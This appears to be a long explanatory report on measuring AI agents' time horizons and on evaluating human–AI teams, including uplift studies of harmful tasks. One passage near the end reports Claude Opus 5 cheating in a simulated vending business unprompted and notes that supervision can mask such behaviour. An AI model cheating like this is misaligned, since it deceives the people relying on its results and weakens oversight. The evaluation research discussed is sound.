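Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They use "messiness" for features of real work that tests tend to leave out, such as unclear goals, missing feedback and changing surroundings. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 such features. Among tasks that took people equally long, agents tended to do worse on the messier ones. They seemed to struggle most when they got no feedback on whether they were on the right track, or when they had to look for information that nobody had mentioned.

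Agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, with no sign of levelling off. But even the messier tasks were fairly tidy. The average messiness score in the suite was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The result is decent evidence that a little mess doesn't slow progress, but only weak evidence about work as messy as research.

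The researchers also calculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from large open-source projects such as Django. Horizons grew exponentially there too, doubling about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The difference may arise because people estimated the times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, which may understate how long a newcomer needs for the easier problems. Early models could solve only those problems, so their horizons would look too short and later growth too fast. The benchmark's makers kept only clearly described problems that a computer could check, so the tasks are real but not very messy.

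### Whose hour?

METR's third check used a small set of changes to its own code, which no model could have seen in training. This is the experiment in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, the engineers who look after the code. Agents given the same tasks did about as well as METR's curve predicts if task length is measured by the contractors' time, but worse than it predicts if measured by the maintainers' time.

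The phrase "a task that takes a human an hour" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which human. On this code, work that took a contractor an hour took a maintainer between three and 12 minutes.

A company choosing between an agent and a freelancer can reasonably measure a task by how long it takes a contractor, but a maintainer deciding whether to delegate a job needs to consider how long it would take her. Suppose a repair would take her 10 minutes and a contractor two hours. If she needs 15 minutes to describe the problem to an agent and check the result, she loses time by delegating, even if the agent always succeeds.

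The ratio might be different for longer projects. A newcomer has to learn the code only once, so the gap could shrink over a month, although Witkin expects it to grow. METR's experiment covered too few tasks to show which is right.

### Code that passes the tests

Automatic tests check whether code works, but a maintainer also has to be able to read it, trust it and change it later. In August 2025, METR compared the two standards by having an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but human reviewers found none that a maintainer could have accepted as it stood. The code often lacked tests of its own, or had problems with documentation, formatting or general quality.

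METR estimated that fixing the passing code would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task. The agent had therefore done a useful part of the work. But a pass-or-fail score can't show partial progress, and the score was either 38% or zero depending on who was judging.

METR later asked maintainers to review AI-written solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half, mainly for poor code quality or breaking project conventions. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* also reports this result. The agents could not respond to the reviews, as human contributors normally can, so they might have fixed some of the rejected solutions on a second attempt.

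Rejections of this kind shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. The agent in the earlier worked example has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.86. Suppose reviewers reject 15% of its work that passes the tests, regardless of task length.

- To have half its work accepted, the agent must pass the tests 59% of the time. It can do this on tasks of about 40 minutes, so its 50% horizon falls by a third.
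- To have 80% of its work accepted, it must pass the tests 94% of the time. It can do this only on tasks of about two and a half minutes, so its 80% horizon falls from 12 minutes to a fifth of that.

If reviewers rejected more than 20% of the work that passed the tests, the agent would have no 80% horizon, because it would succeed less than 80% of the time even if it passed every test.

### Work that needs judgement

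For some work, nobody can write a test. METR's November 2026 update included tasks of this kind that matter for automating AI research, according to Newsroom America. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Apparently a design could meet the bar without being one METR would want to use. The ratings suggest improvement, but they don't provide a time horizon or a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

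Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested agents' judgement over a whole project. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave those questions to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of credit for running AI models. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers.

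The expert reviewers rejected both papers. The agents could do the engineering and proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but they dropped those directions after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own automated reviews contained many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with hours left and more than half of their credit unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

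Two rejections are consistent with METR's curve, on which an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86 would complete only about 5% of tasks that take a person three working months. The way the agents failed is more informative. They left time and money unused, so more of either would hardly have helped. The design also has weaknesses, since the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. It would help to know how a capable researcher new to the project would have done in the same six days.

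Some researchers at OpenAI describe a similar weakness, saying that agents lack "research taste" and produce work that needs close checking, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). When OpenAI asked where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from, the researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some who worked on the initial training said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Agents' judgement may be improving, although a few interviews can't show how fast.

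### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct evidence about real work comes from companies that track how well agents do the jobs their own staff give them. In September 2026, OpenAI published such data for January to July. It used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded. It used estimates of how long each task would take a human, whereas METR times people doing most of its tasks.

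OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could make the measured success rate much too high or too low. If 30 of 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The omitted tasks may also be messier, since it is harder to tell whether open-ended work has succeeded.

Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over the six months before OpenAI's report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also said in the report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is about work under human direction, while METR's horizons are for agents working alone, so the two shouldn't be compared.

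In the November update, agents working on their own had reached success rates of 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours by October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work can look finished and still contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

The rates vary widely between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The broad categories of communication, analysis and research infrastructure may overlap with the narrower ones.

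| Kind of work at OpenAI | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Some of this spread may reflect task length, if monitoring jobs tend to be shorter than coding jobs. But the spread is wide enough that a single horizon for "research" would mislead most people who relied on it. Someone who mainly monitors training runs can hand over far more work to AI than someone who writes the code that serves models to users.

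Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released its Gemini Argon model. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon in Google's data at about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in agents' tools.

### Is the gap really thirtyfold?

Naam calculates that horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's.

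Naam extrapolates the benchmark horizons in his comparison. He predicts a model's horizon from its score on Epoch AI's capability index, on which a gain of about five points has accompanied a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. For OpenAI, a factor of 33 implies a predicted horizon of nearly nine hours. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that value would reduce the gap to a factor of 15 for OpenAI and 27 for Google. By October, OpenAI's researchers had models newer than Claude Mythos Preview, so 15 is probably too low for them, but the gap is large either way.

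Part of the gap may come from whose time is being measured. METR's task lengths are the times of people new to the project, while OpenAI's September report describes its lengths only as the estimated time a human would take. If that human is one of OpenAI's own researchers, who knows the code, the contractor–maintainer ratio applies. Sixteen minutes of an insider's time would then be between 80 minutes and almost five hours of a contractor's, and the factor of 33 would shrink to between about two and seven. Naam allows for a factor of up to ten for this difference, which still leaves a threefold gap. If OpenAI's estimates already describe a newcomer, the difference explains none of the gap.

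Errors in the estimated task lengths could also shorten the 80% horizon. If some long tasks have mistakenly short estimates, agents appear to fail more often on short tasks, which flattens the curve. The curve through OpenAI's two October figures has a slope of about 0.66. If the slope were 0.86 and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the 80% horizon would be 27 minutes instead of 16.

The tasks also differ, because METR chooses its tasks and OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. The researchers may keep the hardest work for themselves, which would make agents look better. They may also delegate long shots because they lose little if the agent fails, which would make agents look worse. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the choice of tasks could widen or narrow Naam's gap.

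OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise since March, Infobae reports. Suppose an agent succeeds on 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of coding jobs. If monitoring grows from 10% of its work to 40%, its overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agent. In its September data, OpenAI saw notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which could have hidden some real improvement.

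How METR and OpenAI judge success may explain as much of the gap as their choice of reference human. A program scores most of METR's tasks, while OpenAI uses a classifier to judge whether the agent did what a researcher wanted. If this stricter standard turned 15% of METR-style passes into failures, it would cut the 80% horizon to a fifth, as in the earlier example. Combined with a fivefold difference between the reference humans, that would account for a factor of 25, most of Naam's 33. The 15% and the fivefold difference are assumptions, but neither is extreme given what METR found about contractors and maintainers.

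So the gap could exist even if METR measured every horizon on its chart exactly. Naam's argument is stronger when it concerns what the charts mean for someone delegating work. That person usually knows the job better than a contractor, defines the task less clearly than a test does, and has to live with the result. These differences apply together, and most of them make the longest job worth delegating shorter than the published horizon.

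If internal horizons grew as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's November rate. Naam thinks the gap is widening instead. But OpenAI changed its method between its two reports, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to small changes in how people ask for work and judge it. A few months of slow growth therefore can't show whether the gap is widening. A longer series with a fixed method, timed human attempts and separate results for each kind of work would be a much better test.

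## Should evaluation target human–AI teams instead of models alone?

Agents do worse on delegated work than on benchmarks, partly because a person has to explain the job and judge the result. Some researchers therefore want tests to include that person. They have a strong case for adding tests of human–AI teams, but the main supporters of these tests don't argue for dropping tests of models alone, and the case for doing so is weak.

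### The argument for centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson's argument for joint tests, or centaur evaluations, has three premises.

1. Benchmarks steer development, because researchers and companies work on what the field measures and ranks.
2. Tests without humans reward replacement. A developer can raise the score only by getting the model to do more of the task itself, and gains nothing if the model explains its work well.
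3. Joint tests would reward helpfulness and intelligibility. When a person has to make decisions with the model's help, an explanation she can act on improves the result.

If all three hold, joint tests would push developers towards AI that augments people. Haupt says on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page that, under the current tests, "we self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily."

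The second premise is too strong. A model that knows no contract law is a poor assistant to a lawyer, so a test of legal skill rewards the ability to assist lawyers as well as the ability to replace them. The premise holds when assisting and replacing call for different behavior. For example, when instructions are ambiguous, a benchmark with one correct answer rewards a lucky guess, but a user would usually prefer that the model ask what they meant.

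The third premise also has a gap, since a developer could do well on a joint test with a model that does all the work while the person only submits the result. The team's score alone would not show this, so the Lab recommends also reporting how well the human and the AI each do alone.

### What a second version adds

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, call the current approach the "Replacement Paradigm", in which the field treats a problem as solved once a system working alone beats people. They share most of the reasoning of Haupt and Brynjolfsson, whose main concern is an economy in which human labour still matters. They also want the change in evaluation to encourage AI with "prosocial capabilities", such as asking good questions, admitting uncertainty, adapting to a partner's expertise and helping the partner learn.

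A test of a human–AI team has to record how the AI affects the person as well as the work they complete together. Suppose two coding assistants each help a trainee fix the same number of faults in a day, but she can fix more faults unaided after a month with the first and fewer after a month with the second. A joint test that counts only the repaired faults would rank the assistants equally. Kulveit and colleagues would also test her without AI before and after, and record her workload, her sense of control and whether she relies on the AI when she should.

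The drawback is that there is no longer a single score. Someone has to decide how much learning is worth compared with output, even if the weights differ for different kinds of collaboration, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

Both versions claim that team tests predict real use better, that they would change what developers build, and that this change would benefit society. The evidence for each claim is different.

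### Do team tests predict real use better?

A model's mistakes can hurt a team more when they are hard to predict. Suppose a clerk has 100 forms to process and time to check 20. Model A gets 10 wrong, scattered at random, so she finds about two and the team gets about 92 right. Model B gets 15 wrong, but all of them are among the 20 handwritten forms. She checks those, and the team gets all 100 right. Bansal and colleagues (2021), whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that, for similar reasons, making a model as accurate as possible on its own can make the team perform worse.

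*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on seven work tasks, both by the work they produced alone and by the work a weaker model produced with their guidance. The two rankings were only modestly correlated, and the model that did best alone lost as an assistant on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no guidance than with any model's guidance. But the recipient of the guidance and the judges were all AI models. A person can ignore bad advice or ask about it, so the result may not carry over to human–AI teams.

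Experiments with users, however, partly support evaluating models alone. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes experiments that randomly assigned professionals to models trained with different amounts of computation. It attributes about 56% of the reduction in task time to greater computation. Training computation, a property of the model alone, therefore predicted much of the time users saved. The remaining 44% includes the effects of better model design and software, but also of what users had learned, which a test without users can't measure.

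These results are compatible. A much stronger model usually helps people more, so solo scores are a reasonable guide to progress over several years. They are a poorer guide to which of two similar models makes the better partner, which is the choice most buyers face. The division of work also matters. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that teams checking whether social-science results could be reproduced did better when AI assisted than when it led, but no better than human-only teams.

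A test of human–AI teams predicts real use only if it resembles that use. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark, uses 45 task templates that its designers made too hard for models alone and too slow for people alone. They obscured the specifications so that models could not work out what to do, and added tedious parts so that people would delegate. Participants rated the tasks as realistic. The benchmark can compare models as partners, but it can't show that teams beat solo AI in ordinary work, because its designers chose tasks on which teams would do better than models alone.

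### Would developers build different systems?

Agent development leans towards what benchmarks cover. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with the jobs people do. The paper's project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, reports that the benchmarks focus on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

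This fits the premise that benchmarks steer development, but common causes could explain much of it. Computers can check code with little human effort, and AI companies employ many programmers. Both facts would encourage programming benchmarks and progress in AI programming, even if neither caused the other. A team benchmark that needs people to run it would lack the advantage of easy checking.

Tests are also only one incentive among several. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that technologists, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to automate. A company that can save a salary has a reason to replace a worker with AI, whatever the leaderboards measure. But developers already earn money from people who use AI as an assistant. Kulveit and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which an automatic classifier counted 52% of tasks as augmenting people, up from 47%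 in 2025. These figures describe how people use one company's models and are weak evidence of what the company was trying to build.

The largest obstacle may be training, because reinforcement learning requires scoring a huge number of attempts and a person can't take part in all of them. Developers would need a signal from conversation logs that reliably indicates good collaboration. Researchers who study how people use computers have questionnaires and trained observers for this, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that neither scales to hundreds of anonymous entries on a leaderboard. They expect a good team benchmark would give researchers a reason to solve the problem. That is plausible, but until someone does, a developer could learn from a team test that its model is a poor partner and still have no affordable way to train a better one.

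### Would society benefit?

Kulveit and colleagues draw on economic models by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation takes over existing tasks while other innovations create new tasks for people. Technology that complements workers tends to raise both productivity and employment.

However, helping each worker doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a firm's ten translators produce 100 documents a week, and an AI assistant doubles each one's output. If lower prices raise demand to 300 documents, the firm needs 15 translators, but if demand rises only to 120, it needs six. The team test gives the same excellent result in both cases, because the number of jobs depends on customer demand, which the test doesn't measure. Replacement can also do good, for instance when people who can't afford an expert get reliable advice from an AI.

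Workers seem to favour collaboration. A survey by the Stanford SALT Lab found that many tasks call for an equal partnership between people and agents, though workers generally prefer more human control. This is a reason to build collaborative systems, but it doesn't show how they would affect wages or jobs. The claim about society is therefore the least certain of the three, and even a successful team test would not prove it.

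### Measuring help with harmful tasks

A model that is better at helping people is also better at helping those who intend harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want safety researchers to measure "harmful capability uplift". This is how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what search engines, public documents and ordinary software already allow.

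Current safety tests mostly ask whether a model will produce dangerous material. Red teams, the people who try to provoke such output, usually stop when it appears. They don't find out whether a user could have acted on it, or could have found the same thing on the web. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions:

- people working without AI but with the usual tools, including web search;
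- the AI working alone;
- people working with the AI, through the interface they would really have.

Their main measure is the uplift ratio, U = HAI ÷ H, where HAI is how well people do with AI and H is how well they do without it. They also define a synergy ratio, S = HAI ÷ max(H, AI), which compares the team with either the people or the AI alone, whichever does better.

Suppose people score 10 out of 100 on a dangerous task, the AI scores 40, and people with the AI score 30. U is 3 and S is 0.75. The team has no synergy, but the AI has still tripled its users' score. The AI-alone score also matters, because a malicious user who learned to hand the whole task to the AI might score 40.

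The ratio can mislead when unaided success is rare. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 5% gives a ratio of 5, while a rise from 20% to 60% gives a ratio of 3, although it adds ten times as many successes. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. But in a small study, the unaided group could easily have no successes by chance. If 10% of people can do a task unaided, a control group of eight will contain no successes 43% of the time.

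Because missing a real danger is worse here than raising a false alarm, Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. They also say that finding no significant difference shouldn't count as proof of safety unless the data rule out an uplift of that size. Few of the public studies they reviewed gave enough detail to judge.

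| Task | People tested | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a biological attack | 15 teams | 0.94 (not significant) |
| Research towards a biological threat (OpenAI) | 100, in groups of 25 | 1.15 (not significant) |
| Drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon, with Claude Sonnet 4 | Not stated | 1.7 (not significant) |
| The same task with Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | 2.5 (significant) |
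| Reconstructing a virus, with Claude Opus 4.5 | Not stated | 1.97 |

Anthropic's studies of weapon-acquisition plans found an uplift ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one report and 1.5 in another. Both are below the ratio of five that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example of a worrying uplift. But a study just large enough to detect a fivefold uplift could miss a doubling, and a doubling might matter a great deal for a weapon that can kill thousands.

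Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they need harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that results on a substitute task explain at least a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks. Their appendix proposes a lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6% of the variation. Under either standard, a model could look safe on the substitute and still be dangerous on the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues also advise testing the conditions most likely to increase harm, such as users with training, better scaffolds and repeated practice.

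### The case for testing models alone

None of these proposals would abolish tests of models alone. In a position paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Haupt and Brynjolfsson ask researchers to "increasingly use" centaur evaluations, and Vaccaro and colleagues include a condition in which the AI works alone. Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers: cheap tests of models alone for basic screening, tests with simulated users while developers improve a design, and tests with real people for systems close to release. The objections to team tests are therefore mainly about how much of the evaluation effort should go to them.

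The most obvious objection is cost. METR can reuse its human baselines for every later model, whereas a team test needs new human work each time. If each person attempts one task, researchers need nearly 400 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the team's success rate from 50% to 60%. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share platforms and recruit crowd workers. They point to LMArena, a popular leaderboard based on public votes, although its voters judge models' answers and don't have to complete a job with them.

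Simulated users would be much cheaper. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), including Brynjolfsson, consider them promising but acknowledge that results so far have been limited. Language models probably show too little of people's tiredness, emotion, bias and variety, so Kulveit and colleagues would use simulated users only for early screening.

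People also make results harder to reproduce, because they differ in skill and motivation and some are much better than others at working with AI. Researchers can reduce this problem by having the same person work with several models and by reporting who took part. Kulveit and colleagues add that a good partner should adapt to different users, so the variation is partly what a test should measure. This is a good reply as long as researchers report how much results vary between users, since an average gain of 10% could mean that everyone gained a little, or that beginners gained a lot and experts got worse.

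Comparing teams with humans working alone is also becoming less reliable. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post, argues that most software engineers now depend so much on AI that they work more slowly without it than engineers used to. In its hypothetical example, a task that took eight hours without AI in 2024 now takes 20. If an engineer with AI needs five hours, the apparent speed-up rises from 1.6 times to four times, although the AI is no better. Time horizons have the same problem whenever METR has to time humans on new tasks, so this is no reason to prefer testing models alone.

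The objection that human studies are too slow is harder to answer. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the model tested in a six-month study has a horizon about a third as long as the current best by the time the study ends. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier human studies, and running new studies as spot checks or when the prediction passes a set threshold. Team evaluation would then depend on tests of models alone, and the formula would need far more data than the few existing studies provide. The *CentaurBench* rankings also suggest that solo scores may be poor predictors of how much a model helps. Findings about people, such as which kinds of explanation help users catch mistakes, may stay useful for longer.

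Some systems will work with little supervision, and nobody disputes that these need to be tested on their own. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, but note that the cars still share the road with human drivers, that operators monitor fleets, and that some cars need a person to take over in difficult situations. Measuring how well that handover works requires a team test, but how often the car needs one can be measured by testing the car alone.

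The same division applies to risks from what an AI does on its own, such as Claude Opus 5 cheating in the simulated vending business when no user had asked it to. A test with a human supervisor could measure how much of such behaviour a person catches. But a careful supervisor might stop the behaviour early and make the model look safer than it would be alone. Researchers need to see both what the AI does unsupervised and what a supervisor misses.

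### If the human contribution shrinks

In chess, human partners eventually added almost nothing to the play of chess programs, and the same could happen in other work. A well-designed team test can detect this. Haupt and Brynjolfsson write the team's performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the AI's budget of text or computing power and L is minutes of human time. They want evaluators to report how much Y rises with each extra human minute.

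Suppose a model scores 60 alone and 75 with ten minutes of human help, a gain of 1.5 points per minute. Its successor scores 85 alone and 86 with the same help, a gain of 0.1 points per minute. The team's score has risen from 75 to 86, but the person now adds only 1 point.

Tests that require collaboration are less durable. The tasks in *CentaurEval* need a person only until models can do them alone, so researchers will have to keep replacing the tasks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists saturation as a fault of ordinary benchmarks, but team benchmarks can saturate too.

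Haupt and Brynjolfsson could reply that the human share shrinks partly because developers aim for models that work alone. This objection has some force, but a chess engine designed as a partner would still have gained little from a player who knew less about every position. People will probably keep a role for longer where they contribute something other than skill, such as the authority to decide or knowledge of their own goals, which even a more capable AI still has to find out.

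Kulveit and colleagues' version of the argument depends less on the team beating the AI, because people value learning and control even when they don't improve the result. Harmful uplift also remains important, but once a user only has to make a request, testing the AI alone would reveal nearly all of the danger.

In some work, human involvement will lower the score. If an AI scores 85 alone and 80 when a person approves each step, a team test can measure that five-point drop. A hospital might accept the drop to keep a doctor responsible for the decision, while a warehouse sorting parcels probably wouldn't accept it.

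## How is the performance of a human–AI team measured?

A full study tests people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI, all on the same tasks. Researchers need both solo scores to tell whether the team does better than the people alone and better than the AI alone.

### Augmentation and synergy

If H is the people's score, A is the AI's and T is the team's, then:

- augmentation = T − H
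- synergy = T − max(H, A), where max(H, A) is the higher of the two solo scores

Suppose people answer 70% of a set of questions correctly, an AI answers 80%, and the team answers 76%. Augmentation is +6 points and synergy is −4. The AI helped the people, but they would have scored higher by accepting its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues' uplift and synergy ratios compare the same three scores by division instead of subtraction.

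These averages don't show how well the team could have done. If the people's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, both are wrong on only 6% of the questions (0.3 × 0.2), so a team that always followed whoever was right would score 94%. If the AI is right on every question the people get right, such a team would score only 80%. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof that combining human and AI answers generally can't produce synergy if the rule for combining them uses only each side's overall accuracy. The team needs some sign of who is likely to be right on each question, so a study should record results question by question.

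### Making the comparison fair

People who can choose when to use AI may save it for their hardest tasks, or for the ones it does well. A comparison of their work with and without AI would then partly reflect their choice of tasks. Researchers avoid this by randomly assigning who can use the AI, or which tasks it can be used for.

Even with random assignment, one small group can be more skilled than the other. Researchers can remove most of the effect of differences in skill by having each person do some tasks with AI and others without it. But a person who has just used the AI may carry an idea from it into the unaided tasks, or may be tired by then. Researchers vary the order so that these effects don't all fall on one condition.

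A single session also measures people who are new to the system. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in an earlier review and found that participants typically took part only once. Only repeated sessions can show whether, after a month, the same people know which of the AI's answers to check or have stopped checking.

Researchers need to measure speed and quality together, since a team that finishes in half the time with twice the mistakes may have gained nothing. They can hold time constant and compare quality, or set a quality standard and compare how long it takes to reach it, as long as they decide in advance how to count people who never finish.

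Different studies also use different units. To compare them, reviewers divide the gain by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

standardised effect = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation

A gain of six points is an effect size of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 12 points, but only 0.2 if it is 30. A study of people with similar scores can therefore report a larger effect size than a study of the general public, even if the AI adds the same six points in both.

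### Budgets of computation and human time

Haupt and Brynjolfsson's formula, Y = f(K, L), gives each model a score for every combination of computing budget K and human minutes L. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab defines the baselines as f(0, L) for the person alone and f(K, 0) for the AI alone. Here is an invented example with two models, A and B, whose budgets are in tokens.

| Human minutes | A, 100,000 tokens | B, 100,000 tokens | A, 1 million tokens | B, 1 million tokens |
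|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 55 |
| 10 | 66 | 64 | 82 | 68 |
| 30 | 70 | 80 | 84 | 85 |

An ordinary leaderboard shows only the top row, where A wins. With 100,000 tokens, A still leads when the person has ten minutes, but B leads by ten points when the person has 30 minutes.

A buyer who needs a score of 80 could use B with 30 minutes of human help, or A with ten times the tokens and no help. If a minute of human time costs $1 and a million tokens cost $10, B costs $31 and A costs $10. If a million tokens cost $50, B costs $35 and A costs $50. The better model therefore depends on prices as well as scores. However, researchers need a fresh set of attempts for every cell of the table, and most cells require paid human time.

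### Problems built to defeat either side

The Lab distinguishes between existing benchmarks that researchers open to teams and tasks designed for teams from the start. The programming problems in *CentaurEval* were designed for teams. Its templates cover three levels of difficulty in each of three jobs: software engineer, machine learning engineer and data scientist. A template qualified only if a widely used model solved at most one of 20 versions of it and each of several leading models solved at most one of ten.

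The 45 participants were computer science students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, with an hour per task. The researchers balanced the order across participants. Copilot also worked alone, and in a fourth condition a researcher helped it past procedural failures without giving hints about the problem.

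A solution passed only if it got through every hidden test, including limits on running time and memory. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 4 as the AI-only baseline.

| Condition | Tasks passed | Share of tests passed | Average time | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 18.9% | 34% | 53 minutes | None |
| AI alone | 0.7% | 19% | 60 minutes | 0.5 million |
| AI with procedural help | 2.9% | 30% | 58 minutes | 0.5 million |
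| People with AI | 31.1% | 50% | 47 minutes | 2.2 million |

Augmentation and synergy were equal, at 12.2 points, because the people did better alone than the AI did. That was almost inevitable because the selection rule kept the AI's solo score near zero.

Each human condition had 90 attempts, so the pass rates represent 17 and 28 solved tasks. In a test comparing each person's results across the two conditions, a difference this large was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). On the hardest problems, the number solved rose from two to seven out of 30, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

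The average times understate the gain in speed because every failure counted as 60 minutes. Removing the failures from the averages implies that successful attempts took about 25 minutes without AI and 17 with it, although people may have solved different tasks in the two conditions.

The AI used more than four times as many tokens in the team as it did alone. The extra computation probably doesn't explain the result, because the AI alone solved only 3.1% of the tasks at least once when given ten attempts at each. These figures are for models available in July 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

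### Exam questions turned into conversations

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested human–AI teams on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. They recruited 650 people online and randomly assigned each one a subject, a set of questions and one of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

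Each person answered three questions alone and nine with the model. Half the people tried each of the nine alone before chatting with the model, while the other half could chat straight away. Participants received $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. For the AI-alone score, the researchers gave each model the full question 50 times and let it answer freely.

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers. The team scores are for people who could chat with the AI straight away. The formulas above give augmentation and synergy.

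| Subject and model | People | AI | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths, GPT-4o | 78 | 99 | 92 | +14 | −7 |
| High-school maths, GPT-4o | 41 | 85 | 70 | +29 | −15 |
| College maths, GPT-4o | 28 | 73 | 52 | +24 | −21 |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 55 | 97 | 84 | +29 | −13 |
| Moral reasoning, GPT-4o | 73 | 72 | 79 | +6 | +6 |
| Elementary maths, Llama | 81 | 88 | 86 | +5 | −2 |
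| High-school maths, Llama | 45 | 64 | 62 | +17 | −2 |
| College maths, Llama | 40 | 41 | 46 | +6 | +5 |
| Physics, Llama | 46 | 62 | 67 | +21 | +5 |
| Moral reasoning, Llama | 79 | 49 | 72 | −7 | −7 |

GPT-4o helped people a lot in maths and physics, but they still did worse than GPT-4o alone, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. None of the positive synergy figures is statistically significant. People were randomly assigned to a model, yet on college maths without AI, the Llama group scored 40% and the GPT-4o group scored 28%. Differences in skill between groups can therefore be as large as many of the effects in the table.

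The AI-alone score also depends on how researchers ask the question. Many leaderboards make the model answer with a single letter, without working through the problem first. GPT-4o scored only 49% on high-school maths when tested this way with five worked examples. Using that score as the baseline would make synergy +21 points instead of −15, even though the team's performance was the same. A claim of synergy therefore means little if the test understated what the AI could do alone.

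Averaged over the subjects, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone. When they worked with people, the lead shrank to nine points, or to five among those who had tried the question first.

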